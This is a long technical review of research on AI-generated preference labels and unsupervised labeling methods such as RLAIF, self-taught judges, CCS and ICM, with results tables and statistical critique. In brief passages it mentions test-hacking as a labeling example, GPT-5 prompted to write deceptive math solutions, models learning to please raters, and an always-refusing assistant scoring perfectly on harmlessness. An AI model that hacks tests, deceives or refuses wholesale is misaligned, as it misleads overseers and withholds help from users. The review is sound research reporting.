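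| Xu and colleagues | Summaries, wins over starting model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, wins over starting model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 55.7% |

In Lee and colleagues' direct comparisons, raters preferred the assistant trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. But the raters judged only about 2,000 items across all the experiments. A test with 500 items would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could miss a small difference.

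The 12-point lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret. An assistant that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, and the raters did not judge whether the harmless answers were useful. Song and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF suggests that the human labels may also have been unusually poor.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still cites Lee and colleagues as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Xu and colleagues' results support this for summaries, but on HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement over the starting model. The difference may come from the training method or the scorer. It may also matter that HH-RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which have different criteria, while Lee and colleagues treated them separately and chose the best prompt for each.

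Labels from an AI judge can train a good assistant even if they disagree with human labels fairly often. Lee and colleagues' reward models predicted held-out human choices less accurately when trained on AI labels than when trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue), but the assistants trained with the two kinds of labels tied. Even labels from the extra-small judge, which matched only 62.7% of human labels, produced an assistant that beat the starting model 68% of the time. One would expect this if many of the judge's errors were random.

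### A judge trained on deliberately worse answers

In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta trained a judge without adding any human preference labels. They built pairs in which one answer should be worse by design:

1. They took 20,582 reasoning requests that people had sent to chatbots.
2. A language model answered each request. It then wrote a similar but different request and a good answer to that one.
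3. The second answer became the worse answer to the original request.
4. The judge, which started as Llama 3 70B Instruct, compared each pair up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning. The researchers kept one explanation that reached the intended verdict and dropped the pair if none did.
5. They trained Llama 3 on these explanations and used the improved judge to produce the next round's.

In the first round, a different model, Mixtral, supplied the explanations.

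The researchers then compared this judge with one they trained the same way on human labels from HelpSteer2. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair counted as correct.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3 70B Instruct) | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
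| HelpSteer2 human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The judge trained on synthetic pairs did slightly better overall than the judge trained on human labels, mainly because of the hard chat category, though a conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. The synthetic pairs train the judge to reject well-written answers to the wrong question, so they would help most if the benchmark's hard pairs also include such answers. On reasoning, the judge trained on human labels scored 4 points higher, even though the synthetic data consisted entirely of reasoning requests.

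Training barely changed agreement with people on MT-Bench, which rose from 77.8% to 78.9% with ties left out, while the RewardBench score rose by 13 points. Noise in the human labels limits how high agreement can go, which may explain some of this gap. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as reward models' RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to over 90, their scores on newer benchmarks don't reliably improve. The difference between 87.0 and 88.3 is in that range, so it is weak evidence that the synthetic labels are better.

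### Guiding the judge with human labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used people to guide AI judges. They began with preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. For each pair, language models described the task, the qualities the user would want, and how to judge the answers. Annotators checked these descriptions and labeled a small gold set. The annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a chatbot run any code, but they made the final decision.

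A group of language models then labeled more pairs. For each new pair, the prompt included up to eight similar pairs from the gold set with their human labels. The researchers sampled several verdicts from each model and pooled them, first within each model and then across models.

A trained reward model's predictions on the gold set determined which pairs were labeled next. If the model gave a gold pair's correct label a probability p of 50% or less, eight similar unlabeled pairs were retrieved. Otherwise the number was 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 90% brought in one pair. After eight rounds, two reward models, one trained only on human-verified labels, filtered tens of millions more pairs without human help.

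| Method of relabeling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The figures measure agreement with the gold labels. If the guided models' errors were independent of the errors in the gold labels, 93% agreement would mean that both sets of labels are at least 93% correct. People without tools would then be right on 81% to 86% of objective pairs, so the guided models would be clearly better.

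But the models' errors are unlikely to be independent of the annotators' errors. The guided models saw labels from the same annotators who made the gold set, and those annotators had used similar chatbots. The 93% figure therefore shows that the models can reproduce the decisions of people with good tools, but it may overstate how often those decisions are right.

The researchers also tested whether each kind of labeling improved a reward model. In one round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labeled pairs to the language models' prompt raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the language models alone.

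A second experiment showed that the human curation worked because annotators had the descriptions of what to look for and could use search engines and chatbots. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, so they were hardly more useful than unguided models. This gain could be chance, since the experiment's three subsets of data differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them. The gain was 1.1 points with the descriptions and 3.2 points with the search engines and chatbots as well.

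The gap grew over the full eight rounds. With human guidance, the average score reached 83.0, including the gain from reversing labels that the process had rejected. The same procedure without human guidance reached 74.5.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Developers can also have a model label every pair and send people only the ones it probably got wrong. Xu and colleagues use the reward gaps described earlier to find these pairs in GPT-4o's labels. They sort all pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and look for two points where the curve of gaps bends sharply. Pairs before the first bend are usually labeled correctly, and people check those after the second.

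The next reward model trains on the high-gap pairs and the human-checked ones. The researchers repeat the checked pairs, typically four times, so that the more numerous high-gap pairs don't outweigh them. They also leave out some of the pairs closest to the second bend, starting with about 60% and reducing the share as the labels improve.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's agreement with the human test labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. The improvement per human label was 15.9 times as large as when humans checked randomly chosen pairs, and 5.3 times as large on Reddit summaries.

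Checking 6% of the pairs can directly correct at most 6% of the labels, so most of the 15-point increase must have come from something else. The researchers concentrated the checks on a random quarter of the dataset and covered about 24% of the pairs there, nearly as many as GPT-4o had probably labeled differently from people. The reward model could then apply what it had learned to the rest of the dataset.

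Two attempts to combine human and AI labels without this kind of targeting achieved little. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of labels for the summaries. The resulting assistant beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one using a reward model trained on human labels alone. Wang and colleagues mixed synthetic pairs with HelpSteer2 in several proportions. The best mixtures scored 85.8 on RewardBench, compared with 85.6 for HelpSteer2 alone after one round of training.

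### What open reward models train on

Open reward models often train on both human and AI labels, which makes the two harder to compare. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained their final models on 26 million preference pairs, but people had fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. They say the leading earlier models trained mainly on unfiltered human preferences and automatically curated synthetic pairs. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

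They also trained the same kind of reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. Three of these show how much the result depends on the test:

| Training data | Labeled by | Chatbot Arena votes | Answer keys | GPT-4 ratings | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | Site visitors | 69.4 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Annotators | 65.5 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
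| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

The three middle columns are PPE Preference, which uses Chatbot Arena votes; PPE Correctness, which uses answer keys; and RMB, in which GPT-4 rated the answers and people checked the result. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes predicted those votes best, and the model trained on GPT-4's labels predicted GPT-4's ratings best. On the answer keys, which favor neither kind of labeler, the three models scored within about 2 points of each other. The datasets also differ in size and questions, so these results alone can't show which labeler is better.

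### Whether AI labels are more often correct

*A Statistical Perspective* treats an AI judge's probability of preferring an answer as a stand-in for the probability that a human would prefer it. By that standard, a judge can at best predict the majority preference more reliably than a single annotator does. It can be more correct than people as a group only when something other than human preference determines the right answer.

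Tests that score AI judges against known correct answers rarely include human annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues pooled the verdicts of all the language models they had used and compared them with their best reward model, which had learned from human-guided labels. The pooled models did better on PPE Correctness (89.6% to 87.2%) and on JudgeBench (87.8% to 83.4%), a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. The reward model did better at predicting votes from Chatbot Arena (79.8% to 75.7%), so training on human-guided labels seems to have helped most with predicting human preferences. But nobody had human annotators label the same questions, so these scores can't show that AI labels are more accurate than human ones.

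How AI judges compare with humans also depends on how recent the judge is. On JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o scored 59.8%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 86.2% in its strongest setting, so GPT-4o's 2024 score is a poor guide to later judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues concluded from their labeling work that language models are already more reliable than typical annotators on math and programming, where few annotators are experts.

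The evidence on the accuracy of unguided judges is mixed. In the relabeling experiment, they matched fewer gold labels than people did, even on objective pairs. But the experiment used a mixture of models, some of them weaker than those added to the project later.

### The judges' own errors

Position bias is the easiest error to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the small version on 21% and the extra-small version on 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always favored the first summary, while the other two favored the second.

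A more accurate judge is not necessarily more consistent. On HelpSteer2, training raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' judge from 65.5% to 71.0%, averaged over both orders of the answers, but the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order also rose, from 18% to 21%. Exactly one of the two verdicts is right on such a pair, so this share is twice the gap between the average accuracy and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, which was 60.6% after training. The trained judge was almost equally accurate whether the better answer came first or second, so most of these changes reflect unstable verdicts rather than a preference for one position. Some would probably have happened even if the order had stayed the same, because the researchers sampled the verdicts at random.

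AI labels can also encourage longer answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels. Adjusting for length reduced the win rate over the starting model from 71% to 59% for the model trained on AI labels, and from 73% to 61% for the one trained on human labels. More than half of each model's lead above 50% therefore came from length, and AI labels did not reduce this effect. The adjustment is approximate, since longer summaries may also be better.

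Style can strongly influence reward models' judgments. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a small error, then varies their style. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that led the field before Liu, Zeng and colleagues' models, picked the correct answer 80% of the time when the styles matched, but only 54% of the time when the wrong answer had the better style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the 26 million curated pairs, scored 95.0% and 86.5% in the same two conditions. Careful labeling can therefore reduce this error considerably, although INF-ORM's weakness may come from human labels, AI labels or both.

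Judges may also favor answers they wrote themselves. This matters most when a judge compares its own answers with another model's. If it only compares its own answers with each other, a general preference for its own writing raises all their scores equally and cancels out. Lee and colleagues tested such a case by having a model rate its own answers from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average rating, weighted by probability:

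s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10.

In the helpful-dialogue task, the judge and the assistant started as exactly the same model. Human raters preferred the trained assistant's answers to the original model's 66% of the time, so rating its own work did not stop the model from improving. The experiment doesn't measure how much the model would favor its own answers over another model's.

### Human feedback inside the judge

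Critics often object that AI judges only pass on older human labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that is already reasonably aligned with human preferences. They show that such a model can improve as a judge without new preference labels, but not that the original labels were unnecessary.

The objection applies less to Lee and colleagues, whose judges were instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Their labels were therefore not simply a copy of an earlier reward model's preferences. But instruction tuning still shapes which answers a model rates as good, and it usually relies on examples that people wrote or selected.

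An AI judge trained on human feedback can average out annotators' random errors, as a reward model can, but not the errors they share. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

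## How a model can label data without supervision

Asking a base model directly for a label avoids the human feedback used to train AI judges, but it rarely works. On three benchmarks, Wen and colleagues found that Llama base models often did no better than guessing. Researchers have therefore tried searching for a set of labels that fit together, on the theory that true labels fit together better than false ones.

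### Separating true from false inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed an early method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They worried that a model trained to imitate people or please raters would repeat errors that the raters can't detect. So they ignored what the model writes and examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. CCS has four steps:

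1. Turn each question into two opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Have the model read each statement and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average activations of all "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word itself.
4. Train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability p that the statement is true.

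No one tells the probe which statements are true. Its training minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" statement and x⁻ is the "No" statement. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to give every statement a probability of 50%. The second term measures confidence and is zero when one of the statements gets a probability of 0.

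| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. Reversing the sign of every weight in the probe turns each p into 1 − p, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as its reversed version, which gets every question wrong. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but you can't tell from the loss which group is true.

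Burns and colleagues scored both ways of naming the two groups "true" and "false" against the gold labels and reported the higher accuracy. This uses a little information from the gold labels, and the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. They also describe a way to name the groups without labels. If "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" fall into opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The group containing that joined statement is the false one, provided that the model can handle "and".

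Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on gold labels was right 83.7% of the time. Some of these models had already been trained on labeled data. On GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text, CCS was right only 61.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers.

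A simpler method that doesn't use the loss did almost as well. The researchers took the difference between the activations of the two statements in each pair, found the direction in which these differences varied most, and split the pairs by their position along it. This was right 70.1% of the time. CCS seems to work mainly because truth is often the most prominent difference left after step 3. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that some other difference may be more prominent.

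The CCS loss does little to stop a probe from learning a more prominent feature instead of truth. A probe that accepted "Yes" for every question about animals and "No" for every other question would also be consistent and confident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that CCS does not optimize for knowledge.

### The score that ICM maximizes

Wen and colleagues, including Burns, designed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to address this weakness. ICM adds the requirement that the model be able to predict each label from all the others, which is harder to meet by accident. It also uses the model's output instead of its activations. Each example ends with "I think this Claim is", and the algorithm reads the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word.

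For the sudoku pair, the claim is that answer A is more helpful and harmless than answer B. The prompt contains the other comparisons with their current labels, then the sudoku comparison without a label. If the other labels favor answers that do what the user asked, the model should give a higher probability to the label that favors such an answer here.

Wen and colleagues call the total over all examples mutual predictability:

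P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples)

D is the labeled dataset, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. A label adds 0 to the total if the model predicts it with certainty, −0.05 if the model gives it a probability of 95%, and −0.69 if the probability is 50%. A high total suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model can recognize.

However, labels can be predictable for a trivial reason. If every label is "True", the next one is easy to guess. ICM therefore counts logical contradictions:

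I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The function c is 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The double sum counts each contradiction twice. For preference labels, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". For math and truthfulness, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. Taken literally, this rule still allows every answer to be labeled "False", so only predictability counts against that labeling.

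The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. At α = 50, a contradiction costs very little. It lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as a single label's probability dropping from 95% to 91%.

### Scoring four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

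1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code. (Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing without solving the problem.)
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The paper gives no numbers for this example, so **the probabilities in the table are invented**.

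| Labeling | Labels of claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the other three | P | I | U at α = 50 | U at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | False, True, False, True | 95% each | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 | −4.1 |
| All true | True, True, True, True | 98% each | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 | −5.6 |
| Inverted | True, False, True, False | 60% each | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 | −40.9 |
| Mixed | False, True, True, False | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | −6.09 | 0 | −304.7 | −121.9 |

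Labeling everything "True" gives the most predictable labels. With these numbers, it scores lower than the sensible labeling at α = 20 but higher at α = 50, because the penalty is so small. Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions in the labels, so they made the algorithm repair them directly. This rules out the all-true labeling at any α.

How much the rule matters depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the algorithm almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label. On TruthfulQA, this rarely happened, and the results were only moderately worse.

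The inverted labeling contains no contradictions, so the rule can't distinguish it from the sensible one. It scores lower only because the model predicts its labels less well. A base model has been trained on a lot of text in which people treat honesty as less harmful than lying, and it predicts that "True" will mark claims that are true. CCS can't distinguish the two labelings this way, because its loss doesn't depend on what the word "true" means.

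The mixed labeling also follows the rule, but it marks both honesty and hacking tests as harmless. No familiar concept fits both judgments, so this labeling scores worst.

### Searching for the best labels

With two possible labels per example, 20 examples already have more than a million labelings, so the algorithm can't try them all. ICM uses a search modeled on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on so that it doesn't get stuck:

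1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabeled examples that are logically linked to labeled ones are, for instance, 100 times as likely to come up as others.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
4. If this causes a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
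5. Compare the new score with the old one. Keep the change if the score rose by any amount Δ. If it fell, so that Δ is negative, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T).
6. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

Suppose only claim 1, that lying is more harmless than honesty, has a label so far. The label is "True", and the model gives it a probability of 20%, so the score is 50 × ln 0.2, or −80.5. The algorithm then picks claim 2, and the model gives "True" the higher probability there as well. The two labels contradict each other, so the algorithm compares the two ways to resolve this and chooses "False" for claim 1 and "True" for claim 2. If each of these labels has a probability of 85%, the score rises to −16.3, so the algorithm keeps both.

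If the algorithm had evaluated the label for claim 2 before repairing the contradiction, it might have rejected a correct label because it conflicted with a wrong one.

The temperature at step n is T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n), with a floor of 0.01. It starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, so in practice the search never gets near the floor. The search has a 59% chance of accepting a drop of 5.3 points at the start, but less than a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.

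A drop of this size is common because every new label adds a negative term to the score. At α = 50, a label with a probability of 90% lowers the score by 5.3 points unless it makes the other labels more predictable. At α = 20, the drop is 2.1 points, and the chance of acceptance after 1,000 steps rises to 19%. This fits Wen and colleagues' explanation that they sometimes lower α because a high value can make the search reject too many new labels.

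They settled on eight starting labels by trial and error. With no starting labels, the model had too little context for the task and did little better than chance. When they labeled the whole dataset at the start, at random or with the model's own predictions, the search often got stuck with poor labels.

A small random start could still push the search toward the inverted labeling. For example, an ideal reasoner might initially give the inverted reading a probability of 1 in 4,400 and expect 95% of labels to follow whichever reading is right. After three inverted labels, it gives a 60% probability to the next label being inverted too, as in the table. After five, that probability is already 95%, so inverted labels are now as predictable as sensible ones.

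Real base models seem harder to mislead with wrong labels. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with only wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong labels in a prompt often did little harm to a model's answers. If a model keeps using "True" in its usual sense despite contrary examples, the search can correct early mistakes. Wen and colleagues ran this test on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and a model that learns more readily from its prompt might be easier to mislead.

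### The cost and a version for larger datasets

ICM takes a lot of compute because scoring a dataset requires one prediction per label, and the prompt for each prediction includes all the other labels. The compute needed for one score therefore grows with the square of the number of labels. About 160 Alpaca examples fit into the model's prompt, and to score that many, the model has to process 160 × 159 = 25,440 labeled examples.

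The search also needs a new score at every step. Wen and colleagues report that labeling 128 examples took an average of 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K. If the algorithm computed every score from scratch, the model would process examples very roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million times. That total grows with the cube of the number of labels, so doubling the dataset would multiply it by eight.

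Long examples cause a further problem. Conversations used to train a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and too few of them fit into one prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore developed a second version that learns from labels by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on them:

1. The base model labels the whole dataset without any examples to guide it.
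2. The algorithm splits the data at random into several parts, called folds, and keeps logically linked examples in the same fold.
3. For each fold, it trains a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds, then uses that copy to relabel the fold.
4. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to match.
5. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them and starts again with new folds.

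Leaving out one label at a time would take 5,000 training runs for 5,000 pairs. Splitting the labels into ten folds takes ten runs per round, plus one on the combined labels. This should be a good approximation if removing a tenth of the labels barely changes what the model learns from the rest.

Unlike the original search, this version never computes U and accepts every new label, so a round can make the labels less coherent. It also begins by labeling everything with the model's own guesses, a starting point that often trapped the original search. Relabeling a whole fold at once may avoid the trap, but the paper doesn't compare the two versions on the same data.

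The published steps also seem to weaken the separation between folds. After the first round, each copy starts from a model that has already trained on all the current labels, including those it is about to replace. That should make old mistakes harder to remove. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes a closely related procedure that trains from scratch each round, and warns that continuing from the previous round's model usually leads to degenerate output.

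### Where the information comes from

An algorithm that labels data without supervision still needs information about which labels are correct. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, which shares an author with the ICM paper, identifies pretraining as the source. On this account, the base model supplies a prior, an estimate of how likely each complete set of answers is before anyone provides labels, and searching for coherent answers finds the set that is most likely under this prior.

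The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

If the probabilities are those of an ideal reasoner, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that all the answers occur together. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. Among that 70%, half put mustard on burgers, half put ketchup on fries, and the two choices are independent. Mustard (35%) is therefore a better guess than mayonnaise (30%) for burgers alone, and ketchup is better than mayonnaise for fries alone by the same margin. But only 17.5% of people choose both mustard and ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer.

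Coherence can also be read as compression. Encoding a set of labels with the model's predictions takes −χ bits. If the model assigns 95% probability to each of 1,000 true-or-false labels, the whole set takes about 74 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for labels with no pattern. Preferring coherent labels is therefore a form of regularization, the standard practice of penalizing complicated explanations so that a model doesn't memorize its training data. Here a labeling counts as simple if it follows a pattern the base model has already learned.

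Coherence measures how predictable each answer is from the earlier ones, while ICM's score measures how predictable each label is from all the others. Suppose 1% of people put peanut butter on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Each choice then predicts the other with certainty, so peanut butter gets a perfect score for mutual predictability, just as mayonnaise does. Its coherence is much lower because the pair is rare. An unlikely set of labels can therefore score well under ICM if the labels predict one another, as in the inverted labeling. Philosophers have similarly objected to theories in which beliefs justify each other, because the support is circular.

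### What the theory guarantees

The paper's central results concern a setting in which some correct labels are available. Suppose someone knows the correct answers to N questions drawn at random from a set, and chooses the labeling of the whole set that best balances fit to those answers against a penalty for low coherence. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is then at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2B + log₂ e.

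B is the number of bits needed to encode the correct labeling under the model's prior. The more probability the prior assigns to the correct labeling, the smaller B is and the stronger the guarantee. This supports using a base model as the prior, because pretraining has fitted it to a very large sample of text.

The guarantee is weak in practice. In the example with 1,000 labels, B is 74. With N = 1,000 correct answers and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin. ICM uses no correct labels, so N is 0 and the formula guarantees nothing.

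For methods without labels, the paper suggests that pretraining text takes the place of the N correct answers. A model pretrained on many correct statements about a subject has, in effect, already trained on labels for it. If so, maximizing coherence alone would give the same result as balancing coherence against known answers, as long as the number of unlabeled questions is right. The paper presents this as a conjecture, and its argument depends on two approximations that it doesn't prove. The right number of questions depends on how much relevant material was in the pretraining data, which outsiders usually can't measure.

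The theory's definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the examples makes no difference, but order does affect both prompts and fine-tuning. The proofs apply to coherence as defined above, not to ICM's own score, and the paper says a similar analysis of that score was difficult or intractable.

The paper also proves that the prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the highest guaranteed minimum in rare, very bad cases. Another form of regularization could still do better on typical data, and the paper acknowledges that it does not compare the two.

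For labeling, the most important condition is that the true answers be more coherent, according to the model, than a typical set of answers sampled from it. The search tends to correct the model's errors on individual questions if they conflict with the rest of what the model has learned. But if a mistake is widespread in the pretraining text and fits well with other common beliefs, it can be part of the most coherent labeling, and the search would then keep it, just as a majority vote keeps an error that most voters share.

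### Early tests of the theory

One experiment in the paper supports the idea that true answers fit together better than false ones. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related math problems, then solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it read solutions one at a time. But when it read the solutions in a group together, the probabilities of the honest ones increased more. Because GPT-5 was asked to deceive, the result may not extend to honest mistakes, especially ones the small model would also make.

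A second experiment shows that more optimization doesn't always help. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly answer 100 GSM8K problems with some of its other answers in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the average was 45.9% when they used each run's best round instead of its last. Some of this gap is luck, since picking the highest of 40 varying scores favors lucky rounds. Finding the best round also requires an answer key, which an unsupervised method wouldn't have. In preliminary runs, the model sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers generated half of the new answers without other answers in the prompt.

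The researchers also tested which kind of model makes the best prior. They used base, chat and reasoning models from the Qwen3 family to score the coherence of eight chatbots' answers, then compared the scores with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena (the Chatbot Arena site). As the models grew larger, the base models' scores came to match the ratings best and the chat models' scores worst. Because the ratings come from visitors' votes, the test measures agreement between coherence and human preferences, although the paper describes it as agreement between coherence and truthfulness.

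## Unsupervised labels on math, truthfulness and preference benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. For each, a base model labeled examples with ICM, and the researchers trained the model on those labels and measured its accuracy on new examples. On three tasks, the model came within about a point of one trained on gold labels. On the fourth, a preference task, it beat a model trained on human labels by 2.5 points. Researchers who re-examined these results in January 2026 found that much simpler methods achieve most of the improvement, and they could not get ICM to run reliably.

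### Four tasks and their gold labels

| Task | What the model judges | Base model | Training examples | Test examples | Source of gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,560 | 2,971 | Answer key, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet checking each step |
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer to a question that invites a misconception is correct | Llama 3.1 70B | 2,560 | 1,000 | Answers marked in the benchmark |
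| Alpaca | Which of two answers is more helpful and harmless | Llama 3.1 70B | 2,048 | 933 | Majority of four human votes |
| Author gender | Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Llama 3.1 70B | Not given | Not given | What the bloggers said about themselves |

On each task the model chooses between two labels, so guessing is right about half the time. Without examples in the prompt, the base models scored 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. The next table shows test accuracy in percent after training on each kind of label. CCS is the probe-based method of Burns and colleagues.

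| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels | Single human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – |

Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very skeptical of these results. They repeated the experiment on several datasets and on a copy of the data without the labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

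ICM's labels did better than GPT-4o's on all four tasks, although GPT-4o is a more capable model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels did about as well as single human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to tune GPT-4o may limit how well it judges helpfulness. ICM may also have done better because it compares related examples and repairs contradictions between them. The researchers describe no such step for GPT-4o's labels.

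CCS scored 10 to 28 points lower than ICM, even though the researchers used gold labels to choose the model's best layer and to decide which group of statements to call true. However, CCS trains only a small probe, while the ICM figures come from fine-tuning the model, so the gap doesn't show how much of ICM's advantage comes from better labels.

ICM also beat commercial chat models by a large margin, but those models had to answer without examples or further training on the task.

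### How close the results are to gold labels

The published margins of error, which are at most 1 point for ICM and gold labels, describe how much the results varied over three runs. They don't include the chance that a different set of test questions would have favored one model or the other. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives about 0.8 points for GSM8K and 0.9 for TruthfulQA. ICM trails gold labels by 1.1 points on both tasks, so the two kinds of labels could be equally good, or gold labels could be about 3 points better.

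ICM also needs a capable enough base model to match gold labels. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about as well as them with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### What the Alpaca result shows

ICM beat human labels on the preference task, Alpaca. Alpaca's gold labels are majority votes, so the result shows that ICM was better at predicting majority opinion, not that it judges better than people do.

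The test also compares two trained models rather than a model and a person. Wen and colleagues don't report how often a single annotator agrees with the majority of the others, so one person might score above or below ICM's 68%.

The 2.5-point lead may also be due to chance. With 933 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the labels were equally good.

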